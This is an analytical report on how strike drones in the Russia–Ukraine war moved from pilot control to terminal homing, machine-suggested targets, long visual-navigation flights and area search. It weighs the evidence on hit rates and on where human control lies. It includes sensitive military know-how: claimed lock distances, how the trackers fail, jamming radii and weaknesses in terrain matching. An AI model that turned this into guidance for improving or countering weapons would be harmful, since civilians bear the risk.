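# How strike drones in the Russia–Ukraine war moved from homing on a chosen target to searching an area for targets

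## The steps of a drone attack and who decides each of them

A strike drone is an uncrewed aircraft that attacks a target, usually by crashing into it with an explosive charge. Russia and Ukraine have both come to depend on strike drones since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) reports that the two countries were producing several million drones a year by late 2025. Early in the war, people made almost every decision in a drone attack. A pilot steered the aircraft to its target, or a planner entered coordinates before launch. Since 2023, onboard software has taken over some of that work. It can keep the drone on a target that a pilot has picked, and it can fly long stretches with no pilot. Several reports also describe drones that search an area and choose what to hit there.

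The most common type is the FPV (first-person view) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers using the picture from its camera. Ukrainian companies built more than 1.5 million of them in 2024, according to a defence ministry count cited in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by CSIS, a Washington research institute. One-way long-range drones are larger and fly to targets far behind the front. The Ukrainian Zozulya, for example, has a range of 1,600 kilometres (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*). A loitering munition, such as Russia's Lancet, can stay over an area for some time before it attacks. A drone's type does not determine who decides each step of an attack, because Ukrainian firms sell the software in separate modules that fit both FPV and long-range drones.

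Jamming and a shortage of pilots are the main reasons for moving work from the pilot to the drone. An FPV pilot needs one radio link for commands and another for the picture, and Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* describes the video link as an acute weakness on both sides. Electronic warfare, the jamming or faking of radio and satellite signals, can cut a drone off from its pilot or from its position fix. A drone that can finish the attack alone is less vulnerable to this. Pilots are also scarce, and the enemy hunts them. A training analyst in a Ukrainian National Guard drone unit, interviewed in C4ISRNET's *Of fiber optics and FPVs* (2025), said it takes three months or more to bring a complete novice to beginner level. The analyst estimated that the best FPV pilots succeed in 70 to 80 percent of missions and new ones in as few as 20 percent. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use drones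 with autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

### Seven steps, five arrangements

A drone attack has seven steps. Navigating is getting the drone to where the target is or may be. Finding is noticing that something is there, such as a shape under a tree line. Recognising is assigning the object to a target class, such as tanks, trucks or people. Selecting is deciding to attack a particular object, for example one truck and not the one behind it. Approving is giving permission to attack. Closing in is flying the last stretch to the target, and striking is the impact or detonation.

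There is no standard list of the steps in a drone attack. CSIS splits target recognition alone into detecting, classifying and tracking. The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015) also includes prioritizing targets and timing the shot and the detonation. It describes all of these as tasks that some militaries had already automated, years before this war.

The difference between recognising and selecting a target causes the most confusion. Software that draws a frame around a truck has recognised it. The pilot selects the truck if nothing happens until they tap the frame, but the software selects it if the drone dives on whatever it frames. Selecting and approving are also easy to confuse, since a pilot at the controls does both with one movement of the thumb. They are separate steps when software proposes a target and a person approves it, or when a pilot has to ask a commander for approval.

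The division of steps between people and the drone depends on how the drone is controlled. Under full piloting, a person carries out every step over a radio or cable link. In terminal homing, the pilot flies the drone most of the way and picks the target on the screen, then the drone steers itself over the last stretch. In a long autonomous flight, people choose the target before launch and the drone steers itself for most or all of the route.

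In machine suggestion, software points out possible targets and a person chooses which to attack. Kuzakov and Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it") quotes an enthusiastic description in which the software can detect a target from a kilometre away and mark it with a square when the user may not see it at all.

In area search, people draw a search box (a bounded piece of ground, usually with a time limit) and load one or more target classes onto the drone. The drone looks for matching objects inside the box and attacks what it finds without a person approving the individual target.

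| Step | Full piloting | Terminal homing | Long autonomous flight to a chosen target | Machine suggestion, human choice | Area search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating | Pilot | Pilot | Drone, on a route people planned | Pilot | Drone, within the search box |
| Finding | Pilot or spotter | Pilot or spotter | People, before launch | Software and pilot | Drone |
| Recognising | Pilot | Pilot | People, before launch | Software proposes, pilot checks | Drone, using classes people loaded |
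| Selecting | Pilot | Pilot | People, before launch | Pilot | Drone |
| Approving | Pilot or commander | Pilot or commander | People, before launch | Pilot or commander | Nobody for the individual target; people approve box and classes |
| Closing in | Pilot | Drone | Drone | Pilot or drone | Drone |
| Striking | Pilot | Drone | Drone | Pilot or drone | Drone |

The drone selects the target only in area search. But the last two steps are the same in area search and terminal homing, so someone who sees only the final dive cannot tell which one was used.

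The arrangements also differ in machine authority, the range of decisions left to the drone once people can no longer intervene. If the link breaks during terminal homing, the drone still has to steer, but a person has already chosen the target. In area search, the drone must then carry out every step itself, from finding a target to striking it.

A real attack may not fit a single column of the table. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) describes a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia. According to experts and Ukrainian officials, people sent the drone to a particular petrol station, and its software then picked the exact object to aim at there by itself.

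The table runs from full piloting to area search, but armies did not adopt the arrangements in that order. TWZ's *Drone Warfare's Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* points to existing cruise missiles that attack a target programmed before launch with no further help. Naval mines have long gone off against whatever matches a signature. In this war, armies have moved both away from full piloting and back to it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) recounts that both armies had trouble with machine vision (software that stores a picture of the target and follows it) in 2024 and early 2025, and turned to fibre-optic drones. This newer weapon is fully piloted, through a trailing cable that jammers cannot affect. All five arrangements are best thought of as options that a unit may have on the same day.

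### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses a different vocabulary, in which a person is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Many people still use the definitions from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012). With a human in the loop, a weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does so under the supervision of an operator who can override it. With a human out of the loop, it can do so without any human input.

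People who say a person is "in the loop" rarely say which loop they mean. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, traces the phrase to a 1965 review for NASA, when it described fairly simple control systems. He argues that a person's place in the loop now depends on how one draws it. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card that Principles into Practice made with the British defence laboratory Dstl, shows this with an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and launches the missile, which flies to a set volume of air, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and steers into it. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance.

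Terminal homing works the same way, so both labels fit it. With area search, the labels can contradict each other. An officer who sets the search area and loads the target classes could reasonably claim to be in the loop. DiNapoli notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary general, regards a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. Most readers would want to know that the drone now selects the target instead of a person, but neither description includes this.

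The labels also set no minimum for what the person has to do. Human Rights Watch recognized this problem early and counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because human supervision was so limited. One example in its report is a gun system for shooting down rockets and mortar shells, whose operator has about half a second to overrule it. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* improves on the labels by separating three decisions: defining what to attack, selecting it and engaging it. People define the signature that sets off a naval mine, and the mine selects and engages the target, which makes it "two-thirds autonomous". By the same count, a drone that searches an area for targets would also be two-thirds autonomous if people load its target classes.

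### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: *The war in Ukraine is spurring a revolution in drone warfare* (2023) describes a Ukrainian drone that stayed locked on a preselected target despite jamming.
- Second half of 2023: Russia introduces Lancet-3 loitering munitions with machine vision, by the Institute for the Study of War's dating.
- March 2024: Ukrainian forces demonstrate drones with machine vision, according to the Institute for the Study of War.
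- Mid-2024: Russian fibre-optic drones start to cause Ukrainian forces serious problems, in the same institute's account.
- December 2024: Ukraine attacks near Lyptsi with ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry; people steered the machines remotely, CSIS notes.
- May 2025: A Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist reports Russian drones that select targets without an operator's approval, as relayed by the Institute for the Study of War.
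- September 2025: Two Ukrainian companies announce mass production of FPV drones with terminal homing, according to Ukraine’s Arms Monitor's *The Fourth Law*.
- September 2025: Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) relays reports of Ukrainian drone groups that settle the timing of an attack among themselves.
- November 2025: Ukraine has rolled out dozens of lock-on systems, some of them in thousands of drones, Pavlov and Hunder report.
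- 6 July 2026: A Russian drone that reportedly chose its own aim point kills three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, according to Kramer.
- August 2026: Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a reported Ukrainian test that left the final decision to the machine.
- 2 December 2026: Russia strikes Kyiv with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, Kryzhanivska reports.

### How to read the sources

CSIS found that Ukraine has no legal or policy definition of autonomy, and that Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for any drone without a crew. The attack near Lyptsi shows how easily this usage can mislead, because an operation with no soldiers on the ground can still have a person steering every machine. To judge a claim of autonomy, a reader needs to know which of the seven steps the software performed and how the source could know.

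Intelligence services are often the first to examine captured enemy weapons, but they also have a reason to make the enemy look dangerous, particularly if their country needs weapons and money from its allies. Ministry statements are good evidence of what a government has ordered or permits, but much weaker evidence of how well a weapon works. In May 2025 the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced a carrier drone that could find and strike targets on its own, but the Institute for the Study of War judged that it was unclear how autonomous the drone really was. Policy statements can also become outdated quickly. Ukraine's position in November 2025 was that a human must make any decision to strike, and the reported test came up for discussion nine months later.

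Drone makers know their software best, but they also have a reason to overstate what it can do. In 2025, The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* reported that a Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, expected drones that could work on their own by the end of that year. In early 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which drew on more than a dozen interviews, still found no weapon that combined navigation, detection, selection and strike. Makers' complaints deserve more trust than their promises, because complaints are unlikely to help sales. In May 2025, one Ukrainian manufacturer with almost two years of testing called machine vision "raw".

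Wreckage is harder to exaggerate, but it has to be interpreted. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators found a small Nvidia computer and no antenna. The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio. The computer alone is much weaker evidence that the drone selected its own target, since the Vector, a German-made reconnaissance drone that does not itself attack, carries the same family of module. The code would show whether the drone selected targets, and Ukrainian officials said they could read it and that it listed the kinds of target. Kramer writes that Nvidia confirmed the make of the computer from photographs, but the officials are the only source for what the code contained.

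A Ukrainian video feed intercepted by Russian forces shows a drone flying on after its link failed (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*). Footage of a dive cannot show who picked the target beforehand, and armies mostly publish videos of their hits.

Witness accounts are limited in a similar way. The Ukrainian pilot known as Mex told Reuters that a 20-kilometre strike would have been impossible without the guidance software. A pilot can often tell when the link dropped and whether the lock held, but even in that account the target was only "what appeared to be" a Russian tank. Bystanders know less, because piloted and self-guided drones look alike from the ground.

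Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) both covered the Zaporizhzhia strike by retelling the same New York Times investigation, so they are not independent sources.

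## Terminal homing on a target that a person has picked

The Fourth Law demonstrated terminal homing to CSIS with an FPV drone and a moving truck. The pilot found the truck in an enlarged part of the picture and flipped a switch, and a red square closed around it. From then on, one algorithm followed the truck from frame to frame while another flew the drone. A neural network, a program that learns from example pictures, redrew the outline as the truck moved.

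Throughout the dive, the software repeatedly finds the marked object in the newest picture, measures how far it lies from the point the drone is heading for, and steers to close the gap. The camera and computer are both on board, so none of this needs a radio link, and the drone continues on its own if the link fails. While the link holds, the pilot may still be able to make small changes to the drone's path, as is possible with VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, according to CSIS.

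In the Ukrainian video feed that Russian forces intercepted, the link cut out several times during the drone's approach. At 56 seconds, an on-screen message showed that the drone was awaiting confirmation of a target. According to the analysis that Euromaidan Press relayed, the word "Aim" changed to "Attacking" at 1:02. About six seconds passed between the prompt and the attack, although the pilot may have been watching the target for longer.

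The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a combat strike of this kind in the occupied village of Borysivka. A Ukrainian crew suspected that an enemy drone team was hiding in some warehouses, where Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary FPV drones. The crew used a Bumblebee, a small quadcopter from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The pilot and navigator compared the camera picture with a map, agreed on a building and released the drone. It lost its link on the way down but still hit the outer wall, while a second drone filmed. Nobody could tell whether the explosion had harmed any soldiers.

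### Following pixels and recognising objects

The older form of this software, pixel lock, stores a small patch of the picture and looks for the closest match in each new frame. It has no information about what the patch shows, so a pilot can lock onto a bunker or a wall as easily as a tank, but the software cannot distinguish a bad target from a good one. The New York Times watched a test by NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company whose Underdog module adds pixel lock to other makers' drones. When the drone's camera turned towards the van where the test pilot was sitting, he could briefly have locked the drone onto himself.

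Shade and tree cover can defeat pixel lock because they change the patch of pixels being tracked. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compared the usual Ukrainian lock-on software with the focus tracking in an ordinary digital camera. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told the newspaper that his software could also recognise a target again as it passed through shadows or treelines. The article is undated but probably comes from autumn 2025, since it quotes an August 2025 interview as recent.

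That description of the usual software is about a year old, and sellers now routinely advertise object recognition. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), staff at a Fourth Law test site said their drone's neural network uses hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects.

Recognising a target again also involves deciding whether it is the same one. Suppose a pilot locks onto a truck, the truck drives under some trees, and three seconds later a truck comes out on the other side. A pixel tracker may have lost the truck or may now be following a branch. Software with target recognition detects a truck near the predicted position and resumes the chase. It treats the two sightings as the same truck, which is usually correct.

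But the pilot chose one particular truck. If two were standing under the trees, the software has to identify the right one, possibly when the pilot can no longer correct it. This is a much narrower judgement than deciding what to attack. The pilot has still selected the target, but the drone follows that selection only if the software identifies the right truck. A mistake matters little if both trucks belong to the same military column, but a great deal if one of them is a civilian lorry on the same road.

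### Lock distances and the time without control

The Fourth Law's TFL-1 is one of the best-documented modules. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* relays a Le Monde report that it takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres. A soldier in the trials said it could track a moving target from 400 metres. A year later, NPR reported 500 metres for the same module.

Some claimed ranges are longer. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, covered the Kolibri 10 Advance, a new Ukrainian FPV drone with a TFL-1. The drone's makers say a pilot can mark a target up to 1,000 metres away, including a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour. The Underdog's range began at 400 metres and reached 2,000 by the summer of 2025. ZIR, another Ukrainian maker, gave CSIS a figure of 1 kilometre. Most of these are makers' maximum figures, and smoke, trees or a cheap camera may force a pilot to wait until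 the drone is much closer.

The lock-on distance determines how long the drone may fly without anyone able to intervene. A drone that locks on at 500 metres and flies at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour) needs 25 seconds to reach a stationary target. If the link drops at the moment of lock, nobody can steer the drone or call it off during that time. The table applies the same illustrative speed to the other claims.

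| Module | Claimed lock distance | Relayed by | Time to a stationary target at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underdog, early version | 400 m | The New York Times | 20 s |
| TFL-1 | 400–500 m | Velhan, NPR | 20–25 s |
| TFL-1 on the Kolibri 10 Advance | Up to 1,000 m | DroneXL | Up to 50 s |
| ZIR | 1,000 m | CSIS | 50 s |
| Underdog, summer 2025 | 2,000 m | The New York Times | 100 s |

A longer lock distance protects against jamming, as makers advertise, but it also proportionally lengthens the time in which a pilot may be unable to stop an attack. For the Underdog, both the lock distance and that time grew fivefold in about a year and a half.

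The time without control may be shorter than the figure in the table. CSIS reports that portable Russian jammers protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. A pilot who locks on at 500 metres would then keep the link for the first part of the dive and lose it for the last 10 to 15 seconds. If a hill blocks the signal or a long-range jammer covers the area, the pilot could lose the link for the full 25 seconds. If the target is a truck driving straight away from the drone at 10 metres a second, the drone closes the gap at only 10 metres a second and takes 50 seconds to reach it.

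### How much the hit rate improves

Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade using his products had raised its hit rate from 20 to 80 percent, though he called these results preliminary. Stanislavova (2026), in *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge*, reports that the company generally promises two to four times as many successful missions and that more than 70 Ukrainian units use its guidance systems. The brigade's fourfold increase would be at the top of the promised range.

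CSIS interviewed officials and manufacturers and reported similar success rates, of 10 to 20 percent without such guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it. In 2024, Max Makarchuk of the Ukrainian defence accelerator Brave1 had already said that AI could raise the hit rate to 80 percent, from 30 to 50 percent at the time, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones*. The later results may still be correct, but they come largely from people who expected this number and had an interest in reaching it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

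The most useful figures on hit rates come from soldiers. In the TFL-1 trials that Velhan describes, the first ten launches all hit their targets. The Nemesis brigade then bought 100 modules and used them in combat. A pilot with the call sign Jazz said roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded.

Twenty strikes is a small sample. If exactly ten succeeded and the strikes were independent, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). An 80 percent rate is hard to fit with this result, because it would produce ten or fewer hits in only about one of every 400 sets of 20 strikes. But these were the brigade's first attempts, and crews usually improve. A 50 percent rate is also two and a half times the 20 percent Azhnyuk gave as the other brigade's starting point, which would be within the company's general claim. Nemesis did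 not give its own earlier hit rate, so nobody can work out how much the module helped there.

Terminal homing helps weak pilots most. Operators told CSIS that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time. A module that brought everyone to 50 percent would greatly improve a novice's results but do almost nothing for the best pilots. Similarly, Litnarovych's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* repeats a claim by the British military broadcaster BFBS Forces News that inexperienced operators become up to four times more effective. Ukrainian technicians told the New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control.

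None of these figures comes with a definition of a hit. The Borysivka strike would probably count as one, since the drone reached the building the crew had picked. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius". The drone will usually reach a tank but may not hit a weak point, so the tank may survive.

Even a doubling of the hit rate would explain why the modules have spread. A TFL-1 adds about 10 percent to the price of a drone, so the cost of each hit would fall by about 45 percent. By the end of 2025, NORDA had supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 Underdogs. DroneXL cites a report that Ukrainian factories fit TFL modules to tens of thousands of drones a month. Fully piloted drones were still far more common at the end of 2025 and caused most battlefield wounds, according to the New York Times.

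Russia used target lock in combat on its Lancet-3 loitering munitions before most of these Ukrainian modules existed. The Institute for the Study of War relays reports of glitches in the Lancet-3's autonomous lock-on. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that modules for target recognition and terminal guidance came into wide use on Russian drones before 2025. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press in 2026 that a Russian operator still had to determine the target, and that the drones were getting better at pursuing it afterwards.

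### How homing fails

If the link drops before the pilot has locked on to a target, the drone has nothing to home on and the mission may fail. Locking on early is difficult because a distant target may cover only a few pixels. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that detection is much less reliable at that size, so good cameras matter a lot.

After the tracker locks on to a target, it can drift off it. A target looks ten times as wide from 50 metres as it does from 500, so the software has to keep updating its stored image of the target as the drone approaches. Each update can add a little of the background to that image, and after enough updates the drone may follow the road beside a truck instead of the truck itself.

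The software can also switch to a similar object. Target recognition helps prevent drift from a truck to the road, because the two look different, but it helps less in preventing a switch to another truck. Public demonstrations have hardly tested for such switches. In NORDA's exercise, a black SUV drove along the edge of some fields for half an hour and could not escape the drone. The New York Times pointed out that there were no other vehicles, moving or parked, to confuse the software, and that the drone never lost sight of the SUV. The Fourth Law's demonstration for NPR also used one car, on a dirt road.

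These easy conditions may explain why makers advertise locks on vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour, while Euromaidan Press (2025) wrote in September 2025 that Ukraine's AI drones could not reliably hit moving targets. A module that always keeps its lock on a lone car crossing open ground could still lose a truck weaving between wrecks and hedges.

An attack can also go wrong when the tracking works perfectly, because the scene can change after lock. In 25 seconds, a person walking at a normal pace covers about 35 metres, enough to leave a house and reach a vehicle parked outside. The vehicle's crew could also climb out and surrender, or medics could arrive. The drone would still be homing on the right object, but the pilot's reason for attacking it might no longer hold.

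A pilot with a working link can break off the attack. NORDA's test pilot did so twice, taking back control just before the drone reached the SUV's windshield. Without a link, the software would have to detect that the situation had changed, and lock-on software only looks for the target. Even a more advanced drone may miss an obvious change. A Ukrainian pilot of the German-made HX-2 said in DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) that its software could identify targets but could not determine whether one had already been destroyed.

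### Choosing among the software's suggestions

Machine suggestion changes little on the pilot's screen. Boxes appear around possible targets, so the pilot no longer has to search the bare picture.

Ukraine's Azov Corps published videos of such an interface in late 2025, from strikes near the town of Dobropillia. According to an analysis by the German newspaper Bild, relayed in OSINTukraine's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control*, green boxes mark potential targets and purple boxes mark targets the system has already recognised. A box turns red once the operator approves the attack with the cursor. The system can follow several objects at once, and the operator can rank them.

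Bild confirmed the footage with a Ukrainian source who works with the drones and preferred the term "advanced computer vision" to AI. The videos are good evidence that a person approved the attacks they show, but they are not evidence about attacks the corps did not publish. Sergey Sumlenny, who directs a research centre in Berlin, told Bild that nobody was using fully automatic strikes at that stage, because the front was too chaotic and drones might hit friendly equipment.

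The Bumblebee works in a similar way, according to a source close to its maker, Perennial Autonomy (formerly Project Eagle). The source, quoted in Rozouvan (2026), *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*, said the software identifies targets "which the human operator then chooses from". The source added that the company deliberately built the drone not to be fully autonomous and does not support fully autonomous target selection. The company has sent tens of thousands of Bumblebees to Ukraine.

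Some soldiers make the drone sound less restricted. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, members of the Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that the Bumblebee can pick out a target from a database, lock on and strike, with or without a pilot. The two accounts may well agree, since the crew at Borysivka belonged to the same brigade and their drone also flew "without a pilot" in that it finished the attack alone after two people had chosen the building. But the unnamed source offered no test of what the software can do.

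The person has an even smaller role with the HX-2. Its pilot told DW that the software selects a target, the pilot confirms it, and the drone then flies on by itself. Unlike an operator choosing among several boxes, one who answers yes or no to a single proposal may never consider the alternatives.

How meaningful the human choice is depends partly on the time available. Suppose the software marks a vehicle at 1,000 metres and a jammer will cut the link when the drone is 300 metres away from it. At 20 metres a second, the pilot has (1,000 − 300) ÷ 20 = 35 seconds to decide. CSIS reports that the signal can lag by two or three seconds, which leaves a little over 30. That is enough for a careful look at one vehicle, but with five marked vehicles the pilot would have only about six seconds for each. The pilot also sees the least detail at the start, when the vehicle is still tiny on the screen.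 The pilot can circle for a second look, but this uses battery and gives the enemy more time to shoot the drone down.

In that time, the pilot has to make the judgements that the software cannot. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent in 2025 that onboard software could tell a tank from a human, but that nobody had worked out how to tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. A box around a person therefore doesn't show whether that person is an enemy soldier. Pilots who look only at the boxes will also miss targets that the software fails to mark. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see.

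Operators may accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, a habit psychologists call automation bias. The worry is reasonable here because the operator is tired, under fire and short of time. But the operator would also make mistakes without the boxes, while searching a grainy picture that keeps breaking up. CSIS argues that the software can reveal decoys and camouflaged vehicles that people overlook, and that it leaves them more attention for the decision itself. The boxes could make the choice better or worse, depending on how people use them.

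A unit could find out which it is by putting some wrong boxes on the screen during training, for example around a civilian van or a friendly vehicle, and counting how many the operators catch in 30 seconds. The share of suggestions that operators reject would be a weaker measure, because a low share could simply mean that the software is usually right. Neither Bild's account of the Azov interface nor the statements about the Bumblebee include either figure.

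## Longer flight without a pilot

Terminal homing covers the last few hundred metres of a flight, but other software can steer a drone for tens or hundreds of kilometres without a pilot. This is most useful where the drone is too far away to keep radio contact with its operator. The Kyiv Independent reports that many strike drones are too cheap to justify a satellite terminal such as Starlink. People can still choose the target of a long flight, but they have to do it much earlier than with terminal homing.

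### Navigating by pictures of the ground

A drone that has lost its satellite signal can estimate its position by inertial navigation. Sensors measure each acceleration and turn, and a computer adds them up from a known starting point. Small measurement errors also add up. If a drone's heading is wrong by one degree, it will be about 1.7 km off its route after 100 km.

Visual navigation uses a camera to correct this drift. Before launch, operators load pictures of the ground along the route, together with their map positions. In flight, the computer finds where the camera's view best matches the stored pictures and corrects its estimate of the drone's position. Radio jamming cannot disturb this comparison, because the camera, pictures and computer are all on board.

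Cruise missiles were flying long distances without a pilot decades ago. The US Navy first fired its Tomahawk land-attack missile in combat on 17 January 1991. According to a history by the U.S. Naval Institute, the missile used inertial guidance over the sea, compared the terrain's height with a stored map after crossing the coast, and matched images of the ground to stored pictures as it neared the target.

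Irani and Christ explained the last of these methods in *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching* in 1994. The computer reduced each picture to a pattern of black and white dots, tried it at every position on a stored map and counted the matching dots. About half match by chance at a wrong position, so the right one has to score clearly higher. Since a single picture could still fit best in the wrong place, an early version took three in a row and corrected the missile's position only if at least two of the matched positions were consistent with how the missile had moved.

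Both armies now have cheaper versions. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, Ukraine's defence ministry described drones that compare roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images. A Ukrainian company, Twist Robotics, makes a similar system called OSCAR, according to NextGen Defense. Russia's version is called Susanin. NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, who said Russia had recently added it to the long-range Geran-4 and Geran-5. He said Russia had already used similar navigation on Lancets and on the smaller Molniya and V2U, which some Ukrainian sources believe can also choose their own targets.

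The evidence for Susanin is fairly strong. Ukraine's military intelligence service examined a Geran-5 that had landed almost intact, and its description matches those on Russian military channels. The Russian claim that the system is accurate to within a few metres has no such confirmation.

### Snow, steppe and changed ground

According to *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), a drone with Susanin looks for matches at planned checkpoints. If it finds no reliable match, it continues to the next checkpoint by inertial navigation. The drone's error therefore depends mostly on how far it has flown since its last good match. With a one-degree error in heading, a drone would drift about 170 metres over 10 km and more than a kilometre over 60 km of snow-covered steppe.

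Snowfields, steppe and open water look much the same from one kilometre to the next, so an image of them could match many places. Kryzhanivska calls visual navigation nearly useless over large areas like these. Susanin also works less well in fog, heavy rain and darkness, and its designers meant it mainly for daytime use.

*UAV Visual Localization in GNSS‑Denied Environments* (Wang, Tsou and colleagues, 2026) measured how terrain affects a similar method. The team took 3,770 pictures on 52 km of flights in Taiwan and matched them to satellite images. Matching worked best over dense buildings, which have many distinct edges, less well over vegetation, and worst over bare ground. Flying higher also helped because each picture covered more ground: 0.37 square kilometres from 250 metres up, compared with 0.06 from 100 metres. In good conditions the method was accurate to within metres, but the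 team ran it on a powerful desktop computer that a cheap drone could not carry.

*Beyond Matching to Tiles* (2026) found larger heading errors around a river in one of its test cities, because water has little texture. But a riverbank can still help, because it is a long line that stays recognisable when the colours around it change. *SASGeo* (2026) lists rivers, roads and railways among the features that may survive a change of season.

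The ground can also change after someone photographs it. The Tomahawk's pictures were usually weeks or months old, and shadows and fallen leaves could spoil a match. Analysts compared the maps with newer pictures at planned intervals and replaced any that no longer matched. A front line changes faster than most landscapes because a day of shelling can flatten the buildings that make a town easy to match.

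A false match can do more harm than no match, because the drone then adjusts its course towards the wrong place. *SASGeo* proposes that software should withhold a position when the evidence is ambiguous. The drone would then drift a little further but avoid a sudden large error.

### The time between the decision and the impact

A drone flying at 150 km/h takes 40 minutes to cover 100 km, 96 times as long as the 25 seconds of terminal homing from 500 metres. Some drones are much faster. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* reports that the latest Geran-5 cruises at more than 450 km/h and has a range of about 1,000 km. The table shows how far a target could move during each flight.

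| Flight | Time to impact | Distance a truck covers at 50 km/h | Distance a person walks at 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal homing, 500 m at 72 km/h | 25 s | 350 m | 35 m |
| 100 km at 450 km/h | 13 min | 11 km | 1.1 km |
| 100 km at 150 km/h | 40 min | 33 km | 3.3 km |
| 1,000 km at 450 km/h | 2 h 13 min | 111 km | 11 km |

After 40 minutes, the truck could be anywhere in a circle of about 3,500 square kilometres, although roads would narrow this down. Unlike in terminal homing, there may be no camera following the truck.

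The flight is also only part of the delay between the last time a person sees the target and the strike. Suppose a reconnaissance drone photographs a truck at 9:00, a commander approves the attack at 9:30, and the strike drone takes off at 9:50 and arrives at 10:30. The flight takes 40 minutes, but by then no one has seen the truck for 90 minutes. That full delay matters more for human control than the flight time.

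How much a delay matters depends on the target. A bridge will still be there after two hours, but a bus may be crossing it. A warehouse that was empty at night may be full of workers by morning. In terminal homing, the pilot can look for civilians just before the final dive. Someone planning a long flight without a pilot has to predict whether civilians will be at the target, and the prediction becomes less reliable with each hour of flight.

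The US Navy had this problem with an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk in the 1980s. A flight of 250 nautical miles (463 km) takes half an hour at the missile's top cruising speed of about 900 km/h. A ship moving at 30 knots covers almost 30 km in that time. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, this version was short-lived because ships could move during the missile's flight and were difficult to identify at long range.

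A data link can let a person make the final decision closer to the time of impact. Later Tomahawk missiles could receive a new target by satellite during flight. Beskrestnov said that Russia might be using hidden radio repeaters in Kyiv to adjust the paths of its drones during attacks. A drone with visual navigation can fly without a link, but it can also carry one. If the link works, an operator can still call off the attack in the fortieth minute of flight. Without a link, the launch is the last human decision, and any time the drone spends circling before it attacks adds to the delay between that decision and the impact.

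### Coordinates, a pictured object or an area

Reports often use "autonomous" for three different kinds of long flight. They are easiest to tell apart by what the drone does if its intended target, such as a truck, has left.

A drone flying to coordinates will hit them even if the truck it was sent to destroy has moved. People have chosen the point on the map, and the drone needs no information about what is there. Ukrainian military intelligence describes Susanin as a means of following a programmed route from launch to target. The drone uses the stored pictures to work out where it is, not to decide what to attack.

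A drone sent to attack a truck chosen from earlier pictures will look for that particular truck. If the truck has moved a short distance, the drone may still find it. If the truck has left the area, the drone should find nothing, but it might mistake a similar truck for the right one. As in terminal homing, people have selected the target, but the software now has to find it again after perhaps an hour, rather than after trees have hidden it for a few seconds.

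A drone flying to an area to look for something may attack a different truck. Only this arrangement is area search.

| | Coordinates | Object from earlier pictures | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people choose | A point | One particular object | A piece of ground and a target class |
| What the drone does if the truck has left | Hits the empty spot | Finds nothing, or mistakes another truck for it | May attack another truck |
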